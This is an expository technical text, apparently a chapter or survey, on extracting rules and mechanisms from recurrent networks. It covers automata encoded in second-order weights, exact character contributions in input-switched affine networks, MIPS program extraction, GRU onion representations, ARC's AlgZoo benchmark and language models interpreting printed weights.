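Clustering and L* both build an automaton from a network's hidden states or outputs, without examining its weights. In most designs the weights would be little help, because a nonlinear function mixes their effects. But in a second-order network a single weight can correspond to a transition of an automaton, and in a network with no nonlinearity the weights give an exact score for every pattern of characters.

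### Second-order weights as transitions

In a second-order network, the weight $W_{ijk}$ multiplies hidden unit $j$ by the input for character $k$ and adds the result to hidden unit $i$. Suppose each hidden unit stands for one state of an automaton, with a value near 1 when the automaton is in that state and near 0 otherwise. Then $W_{ijk}$ is the strength of the rule "in state $j$, on character $k$, go to state $i$".

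Omlin and Giles used this correspondence in reverse, to write a known DFA into a network. They gave every rule the same strength, $H$. For a transition from state $j$ to state $i$ on character $k$, they set $W_{ijk}$ to $+H$. If the character takes the automaton out of state $j$, they also set $W_{jjk}$ to $-H$, which switches unit $j$ off. All other weights between the state units are 0, and each unit has a bias of $-H/2$, which keeps it off unless a rule turns it on. An extra unit, which gives the network's answer, receives $+H$ for transitions that end in an accepting state and $-H$ for the rest.

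When a network encodes the four-state automaton for the no-three-zeros language with $H = 8$, state A is represented by unit A at 1 and the other units at 0. If the next character is 0, unit B receives $8 - 4 = 4$, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98. Unit A receives $-8 - 4 = -12$ and falls almost to 0. Units C and D receive only their bias of −4, which gives 0.02. The network has moved to state B, but imperfectly, because C and D are slightly on.

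Whether such small errors grow depends on $H$. Suppose 000 has occurred, unit D is at 1, and the network now reads a long run of 1s. No other state leads to D on the character 1, so the unit's new value is the sigmoid of $H$ times its old value minus $H/2$. With $H = 8$, it settles at 0.98. With $H = 3$, it falls to 0.82, 0.72 and 0.66, and continues towards 0.5. A unit that starts at 0 rises towards 0.5 in the same way, so the network eventually loses the record of whether 000 has occurred. Repeating this update leads to 0.5 from any starting value when $H$ is below 4, while above 4 there are two stable values, one low and one high.

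A larger automaton may need stronger rules. If many states lead to the same state on some character, that state's unit receives a small unwanted input from each of them, and these inputs add up. Omlin and Giles (1994), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a large enough rule strength $H$ makes the network match its automaton on strings of any length. For one random automaton with 100 states, their worst-case calculation required $H = 13.8$. But when they encoded random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, each network classified 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 without error once $H$ was slightly above 6. When they redirected more and more transitions to a single state, the $H$ required generally rose, as the theory predicts.

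These constructed networks are mechanistically faithful to their automata by design. Each rule has its own weights, so editing them changes that rule. Omlin and Giles do not claim that training would find such weights, though they report Tiňo's observation that the weights responsible for transitions in trained networks are also often about 6. A trained network need not give each state its own unit. Giles and colleagues trained a second-order network with six hidden units on a language whose smallest DFA has ten states, and extracted the correct ten-state automaton from it. Its states must have been combinations of unit values, so no single weight was the strength of a transition between two states.

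Inserting some of the rules before training can bring the trained network closer to this arrangement. Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, found that even weak hints of this kind seemed to make training about ten times faster. *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, also by Omlin and Giles, describes inserting rules that may be wrong, training the network on examples, extracting an automaton, and comparing its rules with the inserted ones. If a rule differs, training may have corrected it, or the extraction may have introduced an error.

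### Removing the nonlinearity

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a network for running text that has no sigmoid or tanh in its hidden state at all. Each character $x$ selects its own matrix $W_x$ and its own bias $b_x$:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}, \qquad y_t = V h_t + c$$

As in an Elman network, $V$ and $c$ give the logits. The initial hidden state $h_0$ is learned. The network is called an input-switched affine network, or ISAN, because its update is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Apart from the separate bias for each character, an ISAN is a second-order network without the sigmoid. A weighted automaton updates its scores in much the same way.

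Other researchers had switched weights in character networks but kept a nonlinearity. In *Alternative Structures for Character-Level RNNs*, Bojanowski, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) used a single recurrent matrix with a sigmoid and let the most recent characters select the output matrix. At each position, they used the longest recent string that was frequent enough in the training text to have its own matrix. With 100 hidden units, this reduced the error on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, from 1.86 to 1.51 bits per character. With 500 units, both versions scored 1.46. Such a network attaches weights to particular patterns, but those weights multiply a hidden state that has passed through a sigmoid, which mixes the effects of earlier characters.

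In an ISAN the effects can be separated by multiplying out the brackets. After three characters, the hidden state is

$$h_3 = W_{x_3} W_{x_2} W_{x_1} h_0 + W_{x_3} W_{x_2} b_{x_1} + W_{x_3} b_{x_2} + b_{x_3}$$

The first term comes from the initial hidden state, and each of the others begins with the bias of one character. Multiplying by $V$ splits the logits in the same way. For a string of any length,

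$$y_t = c + V W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_1} h_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \kappa_s, \qquad \kappa_s = V W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}} b_{x_s}$$

Here $\kappa_s$ is the contribution of the character at position $s$, a vector with one number for each possible next character. This decomposition would not work with a tanh at every step, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs.

As a small example, take a network with one hidden unit, two characters and a single output. Let $W_a = 0.5$, $b_a = 1$, $W_b = -1$ and $b_b = 0$, start from $h_0 = 0$, and let the output equal the hidden value. On the string *aab*, the hidden value goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to −1.5. The contributions are:

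- first *a*: $W_b W_a b_a = -1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$
- second *a*: $W_b b_a = -1 \times 1 = -1$
- *b*: $b_b = 0$

They add up to −1.5, which is the output.

The formula for $\kappa_s$ depends only on the character at position $s$ and the characters after it. The first *a* in *aab* therefore contributes −0.5 at the end of every string that ends in *aab*. Each contribution is in effect the strength of a whole pattern: −0.5 for *aab*, −1 for *ab* and 0 for *b*. The logit is the sum of the strengths of all the patterns that end at the current position, plus the terms for the start and the readout bias.

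### Performance on text

Foerster and colleagues tested whether a network without nonlinearity can model English, using Text8, a body of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The table gives the error in bits per character on held-out text. The figures for the other designs come from an earlier study whose tuning system Foerster's team reused.

| Maximum number of parameters | ISAN | Plain recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
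|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.68 |
| 1,280,000 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

At the largest size, the ISAN matches the others because of the switching. A linear network with one matrix for all characters scored 3.1 bits per character at every size, hardly better than the 3.3 of a naive Bayes model, which treats each earlier character as a separate piece of evidence. In the unswitched network, a *q* five characters back contributes the same amount whatever letters follow it, whereas in an ISAN every later letter transforms that contribution.

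The ISAN does worse than an LSTM on harder data. On the Billion Word Benchmark, which Foerster and colleagues coded as bytes, the best ISAN reached 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, and the best LSTM reached 1.1 with 44 million. They tuned these networks by hand because training took so long, so tuning may account for some of the gap. On Text8, when each input was a pair of characters, the ISAN reached 3.55 bits per pair and an LSTM of the same size reached 3.4. Each of the 729 possible pairs needs its own matrix, so a network of a given size has room only for small matrices.

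The equal scores on Text8 do not mean that an LSTM works in the same way, so the contributions describe only the ISAN.

### What the contributions show

Foerster and colleagues analysed their best Text8 network, which had 216 hidden units. In one example, the network has read "annual reve" and must predict the next letter. The contributions from "reve" and the space before it favour *r*, as in "reverse". The contributions from "annual" raise the logit of *n* relative to that of *r* enough to change the prediction to *n*, as in "revenue". Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

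They also added up the contributions of a word's letters to get the contribution of the whole word. When the network predicted the letters of "than" in one sentence, the earlier words "was" and "higher" both made large contributions. Leaving out "was" made the network less confident, and leaving out both made it much less confident.

Averaged over the training text, the size of a character's contribution falls exponentially with distance, quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the fast decay happens within words and the slow decay across words and sentences. They also tested predictions that used only the most recent contributions. These improved quickly as the number of contributions rose from zero to ten and then levelled off, which supports the importance of the ten most recent characters.

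Surprisingly, when they set all contributions to zero except those of spaces, the median error more than three letters into a word was still less than 1 bit per character. A space's contribution passes through the matrices of all the letters after it. At the end of " reve", it is the strength of that entire pattern, so it can carry information about all four letters. The result therefore doesn't show that the network makes little use of letters.

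### What "exact" means

The contributions are exact in the sense that they always add up to the logits. It does not follow that each one measures the effect of its character, as some further arithmetic with the one-unit network shows. (The paper does not include this calculation.)

Deleting either *a* from *aab* leaves *ab* and changes the output from −1.5 to −1, but the first *a* contributes −0.5 and the second contributes −1. The contributions differ because the second *a* adds its own bias and also halves the hidden value left by the first, and only the addition counts towards its contribution. The *b* contributes 0, yet deleting it changes the output from −1.5 to 1.5, because its only effect is to reverse the sign of everything before it.

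The contributions also depend on where we put the zero point of the hidden state. Suppose we add 1 to every hidden value and adjust the rest of the network to compensate. The multipliers $W_a$ and $W_b$ stay the same. The biases become $b_a = 1.5$ and $b_b = 2$, the initial value becomes 1, and the readout subtracts 1. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every string, but it divides the output differently. We can also subtract 2 from every hidden value instead:

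| Term for *aab* | Original | Hidden value plus 1 | Hidden value minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| First *a* | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Second *a* | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Readout | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Output | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Output after deleting the first *a* | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three columns are exact. In the first, the two *a*s account for the whole output and the *b* contributes nothing. In the last, the *a*s contribute nothing, because an *a* leaves a hidden value of 2 unchanged ($0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$) and so has no bias when we measure from 2. Deleting the first *a* changes the output by 0.5 in every column. In the second column, the deletion removes −0.75 but also changes the start term from −0.25 to −0.5.

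In a larger network, we can add any vector $d$ to the hidden state. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the new parameters are

$$b'_x = b_x + (I - W_x)\,d, \qquad h'_0 = h_0 + d, \qquad c' = c - V d$$

and the contribution of the character at position $s$ changes by

$$V W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}} d \;-\; V W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_s} d$$

The second part of each change cancels the first part of the change for the character before it. The parts left over at the two ends cancel with the start and readout terms, so the sum stays the same. Rotating or stretching the axes of the hidden state, by contrast, does not change any contribution.

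The prediction error is the same for every choice of origin, so a low error is no evidence that the trained network's origin is the right one. There is some other evidence that this origin is sensible. Foerster and colleagues found that the readout bias $c$ alone, passed through the softmax, gives roughly the frequencies of single letters in the text. Adding the contribution of one character gives roughly the frequencies of the letters that follow that character. A hidden state of zero therefore behaves as if the network had read nothing, and each contribution is a departure from that baseline. An exact match would leave almost no freedom in choosing the origin, because it would impose hundreds of conditions on the 216 numbers in $d$. But the match is only approximate, and it was found in one trained network, so researchers would have to check it again for another.

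The rates of decay depend fairly little on the origin, because shifting it adds terms that pass through the same matrices as the original contributions and so shrink in a similar way. The "annual revenue" example depends on it more. Removing the contributions of "annual" is equivalent to starting the network from a hidden state of zero and feeding it only " reve". With a different origin, zero would be a different hidden state, and the network might not predict "reverse" from it. A better test would start from the learned initial state, or replace "annual" with another word, and compare the actual logits, which are the same for every origin.

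Foerster and colleagues also found that the biases of vowels resemble each other, as do those of consonants, and that the length of a character's bias vector correlates strongly with how common the character is. Moving the origin changes all the biases, so these patterns too are properties of the particular weights that training produced.

### Why exact contributions are not a short list of rules

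Only the last character's contribution works like the simple rule "after *q*, the logit of *u* gains 4". This contribution, $V b_x$, is the same every time the character occurs, so a table for 27 characters and 27 possible next characters has 729 entries. An earlier character's contribution also depends on every character after it. A table for all patterns of up to four characters would need about 15 million scores, nearly 12 times the network's 1,271,619 parameters. Four characters would still not be enough, since predictions keep improving until the history is about ten characters long. Most of the roughly 200 trillion possible ten-character strings never occur in English, but very many do.

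A score also omits part of a pattern's effect. In the one-unit network, the string *ab* turns any earlier hidden value $h$ into $-0.5h - 1$. The pattern itself contributes −1, and it multiplies the contributions of everything before it by −0.5. With 216 hidden units, describing one pattern this way takes a 216 × 216 matrix and a bias, or 46,872 numbers. Foerster and colleagues suggest storing these for common strings so that the network can process a whole string in one step, which would save time but would not make the network easier to understand.

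A researcher could keep only the largest contributions as rules. The list would then no longer be exact, and its fidelity would need testing like that of any other readout. The choice of rules would also depend on the origin. In *aab*, the second *a* makes the largest contribution with the original hidden values, but *b* makes the largest after 1 is added to them.

### A network whose matrices do become rules

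Foerster and colleagues obtained a much shorter description from a network that counts parentheses. The network reads round brackets, square brackets and a filler character, and reports how deeply each kind of bracket was nested one step earlier, from level 0 to level 5. The delay forces it to remember the levels. It has 35 hidden units and 12 outputs, one for each level of each kind of bracket.

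In the original coordinates, the matrices had no obvious structure. Foerster and colleagues first separated the part of the hidden state that affects the readout from the part that does not. They then used linear regression to find coordinates in which the second part records the current levels, with a 1 for the level of each kind of bracket and 0 elsewhere. In these coordinates, the network uses only 24 of its 35 dimensions. Twelve hold the current levels, and the other twelve hold a copy of the previous step's levels, which becomes the output.

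The matrix for an opening square bracket moves the 1 for square brackets up by one level, leaves it in place if it is already at level 5, and does not change the record for round brackets. With three levels instead of six, the part that does the counting would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix takes (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1), where it stays. Its columns give the transitions from level 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 2. Omlin and Giles wrote rules of the same form into second-order networks, but here training produced the rules and a change of coordinates made them visible.

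The sigmoid in a second-order network pulls each unit back towards its high or low value, but an ISAN has nothing to correct small errors. If the filler character multiplied a stored 1 by 0.99 instead of leaving it unchanged, the value would fall to 0.37 after 100 fillers. A set of exact transitions could therefore fail to describe the counter on long enough strings, and Foerster and colleagues do not report how the network performs on them.

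Foerster and colleagues also had to know what the network was counting to find the right coordinates, because the regression needed the correct levels as its target. English text has no equivalent list of correct states. They did not obtain a comparable set of rules from their Text8 network, but they expect that automated searches for coordinates that make the hidden states and matrices sparse will be especially fruitful.

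## Reading the mechanism of ordinary nonlinear networks

The contributions in an ISAN are exact because its hidden state has no nonlinearity. Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs have one at every step, so researchers studying how they work have to look for something other than fixed scores.

### Why a character has no fixed strength

A network with one hidden unit might follow the rule $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + b_x)$, where the bias $b_x$ is 1 for the character *a* and −1 for *b*. We can see what the bias of an *a* adds by comparing the new hidden value with the value the network would have reached without that bias.

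| Before the *a* | Previous value | New value | New value without the bias | Bias adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | −0.762 | 0.551 | −0.363 | 0.914 |
| nothing | 0 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| *a* | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.363 | 0.518 |
| a long run of *a*s | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.420 | 0.475 |

Because of the tanh, the same character contributes almost twice as much after a *b* as after a long run of *a*s, whereas without it the bias would add exactly 1 in every row.

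We cannot divide a single output cleanly between its characters either. After *aa*, the hidden value is 0.881. Removing only the first bias lowers it by 0.119, and removing only the second lowers it by 0.518, which leaves 0.244 unexplained. If we remove one bias after the other, the two reductions add up to 0.881, but their sizes depend on the order. Removing the second bias lowers the value by 0.518 if we remove it first and by 0.762 if we remove it last. Without the tanh, the reduction would be 1 in either order. Any list of character scores for a nonlinear network therefore depends on a rule we must choose for dividing these joint effects.

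### Turning a network into a program

If a network's hidden states take only discrete values, its nonlinear update is a lookup table, and a short formula may reproduce the table. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this idea in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. They tested it on 62 tasks in which a network reads one or two lists of bits or integers and produces another list.

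MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It trains five networks of each candidate size and accepts the size if any of them makes no test errors. It then simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state so that the hidden units interact as little as possible, and by rounding any weight within 0.01 of an integer. The change of coordinates does not affect the outputs.

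The third step assigns integers or bits to the hidden states. Suppose the states of a one-unit network lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the states are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces each state with its $k$. A similar calculation works in several dimensions, where the states form a slanted grid with some points missing. If the states form $2^b$ clusters, MIPS treats them as $b$ bits. It tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

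The last step finds formulas for the resulting tables. For bits, MIPS writes several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula first, then searches more complicated ones by brute force.

The program for adding two binary numbers has one variable for the output and one for the carried digit. At each step, the output is 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among the two input digits and the carry, and the new carry is 1 if there are at least two. This is the method taught in schools, and MIPS recovered it from the weights of a network trained only on examples. Michaud and colleagues also used a proof tool to verify that the program adds binary numbers of any length. As with the controllers of Papazov and colleagues, the proof is about the program and does not show that the network would stay correct on much longer numbers.

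For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without the simplification wrote a program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and have updates such as `next_d = -b+e-x+472`. With the simplification, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the output is their sum. Both programs give the same outputs, although the first has no variable that simply holds an earlier number. As with the choice of origin in an ISAN, the network's behaviour is equally consistent with either set of variables, and MIPS chooses the second because it is shorter.

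MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, producing a program with 100% accuracy for each. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write programs from examples, solved 30, but failed on 13 of those that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the score measures how well MIPS extracts programs from networks that have learned the task.

The total of 32 solved tasks makes MIPS look somewhat stronger than it is. Fourteen of those tasks require only summing inputs or copying one input, which a network could do without nonlinearity. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, and also failed on balanced parentheses. The search for the smallest network also helps, and a single hidden unit was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks. Cleeremans and colleagues found that clusters matched the nodes of the Reber grammar only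 when the network had little capacity to spare, and extracting these programs may depend on the same condition.

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons why MIPS fails. In some networks, the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise and nonlinearity distort it. The lookup table then has a few wrong integers, so no exact formula fits it. This happened when the task was to subtract one number's absolute value from another's. In other networks, the hidden state stores a continuous quantity, so there is no table to recover. This is why MIPS failed on all three tasks that involve finding the most frequent number so far. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a future version could include variables with decimal values.

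### Sequences stored by magnitude

A network can also store separate symbols in a way that neither clusters nor directions in the hidden space reveal. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as input. Networks with 48 hidden units repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones practically all.

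A natural guess is that each position in the sequence has its own part of the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between sequences. Suppose the network reads *xdyc* in one run and *bqar* in another. If the guess is right, replacing the parts for positions 1 and 3 in the first run with those from the second should make the network output *bdac*. The parts need not line up with individual hidden units, so the researchers trained a rotation of the hidden space and an assignment of its dimensions to positions, while leaving the network's weights unchanged.

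This worked for large networks but never for the smallest. A variant in which each part stores two neighbouring symbols worked for medium-sized networks but also failed for the smallest. Csordás and colleagues then examined the gates. In a network with 1,024 units, different units abruptly stopped accepting input at different positions. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before.

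The small GRUs appear to store a sequence of symbols much as a decimal stores digits. The number 0.372 can store the sequence 3, 7, 2. To read it, we take the first digit, subtract 0.3, multiply by ten, and continue with 0.72. We can't read the second digit without dealing with the first. In the GRUs, each symbol has a direction, its position in the sequence determines the scale, and the hidden state is the sum of the scaled vectors. When the network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, that symbol returns as input, and the network can subtract it to expose the next. Csordás and colleagues call these hidden states "onion representations".

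To test this account, they changed the symbol at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors, one for the new symbol and one for the old:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The sign $\odot$ means that each hidden unit has its own scale. The parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned. The most important part is $\gamma^j$, which shrinks exponentially with position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended output.

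| Hidden units | One part per symbol | One part per pair of symbols | Scaled symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Preventing the scale from shrinking exponentially reduced accuracy at 64 units from 87% to 21%. Among separate networks trained to recover the whole sequence from the hidden state, the only ones that succeeded decoded one symbol at a time and used each result to find the next.

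The zeros in the first column show that the small networks do not give each position its own part of the hidden state, but that result alone does not rule out their storing positions separately in some other way. In the last column, the scaled intervention works at 1,024 units even though that network does have separate parts. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works because gates closing in sequence are similar enough to a shrinking scale. A successful intervention therefore supports a description without ruling out others.

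State clustering would be misleading for the small networks, as it is for networks that count. In the decimal analogy, clustering would probably merge 0.372 and 0.379 because they are so close, although they store different last symbols.

It is unclear how common this kind of memory is. The scheme suits a task in which the network recalls symbols in a fixed order, but Csordás and colleagues say it cannot serve as general storage. They studied only GRUs, and only the smallest relied on it entirely. They attribute this to limited space, since nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 dimensions available.

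### Noise in place of discrete states

The opposite mistake is to expect discrete states in a network because it imitates a model that has them. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states with fixed probabilities, and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the current state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks with ReLU units to produce sequences of three symbols with the same statistics as such models. At each step, these networks receive random numbers rather than characters and turn them into output.

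The trained networks matched the models on how often each symbol occurs, how often one follows another, and how often the output changes. Torre and colleagues found only a single stable point, although we might expect one for each hidden state, with noise occasionally pushing the network from one to another. When they switched off the noise, the network moved to that single point from every starting position and stayed there.

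With the noise on, the hidden state travels around a closed loop, always in the same direction. It stays in most of the loop's slow regions for more than eight steps before the most likely symbol changes. It then drifts into a zone where a small push sends it quickly across to the next slow region. Noise has a large effect on the path in the slow regions and almost none during a crossing. The size of the loop grows in proportion to the variance of the noise.

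In a network trained on a two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to two groups of three hidden units each, which they call kick neurons. The units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Kick neurons are inactive in the slow regions and switch on when a crossing starts. Two larger populations, about 70 units in all, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or removed the noise to the population that drives them, the network stayed in its current region. Doubling either made the network overshoot the next region. Changing the noise to other units did not disrupt the switching.

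For the two-state model, a description with two states is partly right, because the loop has two slow regions with different output probabilities. It fails for longer chains, in which each state can lead only to its neighbours. Networks trained on chains of three, four or five states did not develop more slow regions. They reproduced the intermediate output probabilities by aligning the readout weights differently with the loop. Counting slow regions would therefore give the wrong number of hidden states, and an extracted five-state model could match the output statistics without being mechanistically faithful. Training rewarded only the outputs and did not require the networks to copy the hidden states.

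### Networks with a few hundred parameters

These accounts explain in outline how a network works, but they do not measure how much of its behaviour they explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, proposes a stricter standard in *AlgZoo*, a collection of transformers and recurrent networks that it released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

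Under this standard, an explanation of why a network performs well must include an estimate of its accuracy, calculated from the weights and not from trial runs. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate and compares it with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. For the same amount of computation, the mechanistic estimate's squared error should be no larger than that of random sampling.

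For the recurrent network with 432 parameters, sampling is hard to beat. The network has 16 ReLU units, reads ten numbers and answers correctly 95.3% of the time. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications. The expected squared error after $n$ runs is

$$\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{n}$$

so 1,000 runs, or about 2.9 million multiplications, usually give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A vague but broadly correct story about the network would not come close to this.

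ARC could do much better than sampling on the smallest of these networks, which has two inputs, two hidden units and ten parameters. Because the network has only ReLU units and no biases, its output is a linear function of the inputs within each of a few regions. Working through the regions one at a time gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 after a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

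ARC also has a second, harder test, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking the sign of a parameter adds one bit, because the sign could have gone either way. For the ten-parameter network, the checks add up to about 40 bits, 22 of which come from two pairs of coefficients that are almost exactly equal. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this condition.

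The 432-parameter network has too many regions to go through one by one, because each of its 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to $2^{160}$ combinations. For an intermediate network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and did about as well as sampling.

On the 432-parameter network, ARC identified the roles of five hidden units from their weights. Some of them track the largest number so far, or the largest number apart from one particular input. This idea was enough to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that do not fit the pattern, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the handmade one. The handmade network shows how a network could do the task, but its higher accuracy suggests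 that it is not a copy of the trained one.

ARC invited others to try, and a reader replied under ARC's post with an account of four units. If $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ the second largest and $\delta$ the time since the largest occurred, the recurrent input to unit $n$ is approximately

$$a_n(\delta)\,M + b_n(\delta)\,\max(S, 0)$$

This formula explains 99.2% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.992$), though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The reader called it "far from a complete explanation" by ARC's standards. It explains little about the other units or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. The reader also only partly understood how the weights produce the coefficients.

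A high $R^2$ also does not determine how often the network is wrong. The errors probably occur mainly when two of the largest numbers are close together, where a small misfit can change the answer. martin keane, a second reader, found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set every input except the two largest to zero, so the mistakes seem to depend on the other eight inputs. He also found that switching off almost any unit reduced accuracy sharply, so an account of four units is unlikely to be enough. Someone replying to his later analysis asked whether he could use it to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

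ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough". In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented the networks in the collection as uninterpreted. The inputs here are real numbers, so the results do not carry over directly to networks that read characters. A small alphabet may make those networks easier to interpret, but the ones trained on text have thousands of times as many parameters.

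### Language models that read printed weights

Researchers have recently tried giving a network's weights to a large language model and asking what the network does. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could often answer correctly. Two follow-up studies, both single-author preprints from November 2026, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Neither used recurrent networks, so they bear only indirectly on extracting rules from such networks.

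Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained three character-level transformers on Python code, English, and Japanese written in Roman letters. A transformer uses attention heads, which let each position take in information from earlier ones, rather than a hidden state passed from step to step. Kundu removed the layers that connect the network to characters and gave Claude the remaining 7.1 million weights. Claude could run calculations on the weights in Python but was not allowed to run the network on any input. It had to name the training language and find the copying heads. When a sequence repeats, these heads look back to the character that followed the current one the first time.

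Kundu had already measured every head by running the full networks on repeated random characters. By his threshold, each network had one copying head among its 24. Claude's answer included that head in all 15 runs, five for each network. Claude multiplied together the weight matrices of different heads and looked for combinations that would produce copying.

The result is strong but less precise than 15 out of 15 suggests. For the Japanese network, Claude named only the correct head every time. For the Python network, it always named four heads, three of which were below the threshold. All the true copying heads were in the last of the four layers, which has six heads, so naming four of them at random would have included the right one two times out of three. However, in every run, each head Claude named had a higher measured score than any it left out, which guessing would not explain. Claude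 also never found the Python network's strongest head for looking at the previous character, which was in the third layer. It had concluded that such heads must be in the first.

The answers about language were much worse. Claude said "English" in all 15 runs, with a stated confidence of 30–40%. It estimated from the weights that the Python network used about 75–100 distinct characters and the others only 26–38, which was a useful clue, but it interpreted both estimates as English. If Kundu had tested only the English network, Claude would have scored five out of five, even though it gave the same answer for every network.

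Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar division in networks that classify images. Claude received about 125,000 weights as text and had no tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, it noticed that the output weights separate four categories (vehicles) from the other six (animals), and it correctly identified the dataset. Ahmed then reordered the outputs, which leaves the network's computation the same. Claude still found the group of four, but it named the categories according to their usual order and misidentified all nine pairs it interpreted, mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse, for example.

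Claude also said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on photographs of animals, and it identified the output for trees as "frog". Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate arithmetic on parts of the network, mostly near the input and output, and fills in the meaning from familiar datasets. He ran most conditions only once, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. Some of the evidence comes from Claude's own reports of which weights it had examined.

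Reordering the outputs is a useful control for any readout, because a faithful description should change only in its labels. For character networks, the equivalent is shuffling the alphabet and rearranging the weights to match. Ahmed also proposes giving a language model the weights and one input, and asking for the exact logits. A language model with a calculator could easily do this for ARC's 432-parameter network, but that would show only that it can carry out the network's computation, which sampling already does.

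## Scoring character patterns in gated networks

The weights of an ISAN give an exact score for every character pattern, but scores for an LSTM depend on a rule for dividing up the joint effects of the characters. Most researchers who have scored patterns in LSTMs worked with networks that read whole words, though the arithmetic is the same for characters.

### Exact splits that disagree

At each step, an LSTM updates its memory vector $c_t$ and its hidden state $h_t$:

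$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $g_t$ is the new information. The score for class $k$ after the last item is $W_k h_T$. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, turn the exponential of this score into a product with one factor for each item:

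$$\beta_{k,j} = \exp\big(W_k\,(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big)$$

When we multiply the factors, the intermediate values of $\tanh c$ cancel and leave $\exp(W_k h_T)$, which the softmax uses to compute the probability of class $k$. A factor above 1 favours the class.

This split ignores the fact that later forget gates may erase an item's information. Murdoch and Szlam therefore define a second split, called cell decomposition. They calculate how much of each item's contribution survives in the final memory, add up the surviving amounts in order, and credit each item with the change it makes to the tanh of the running total.

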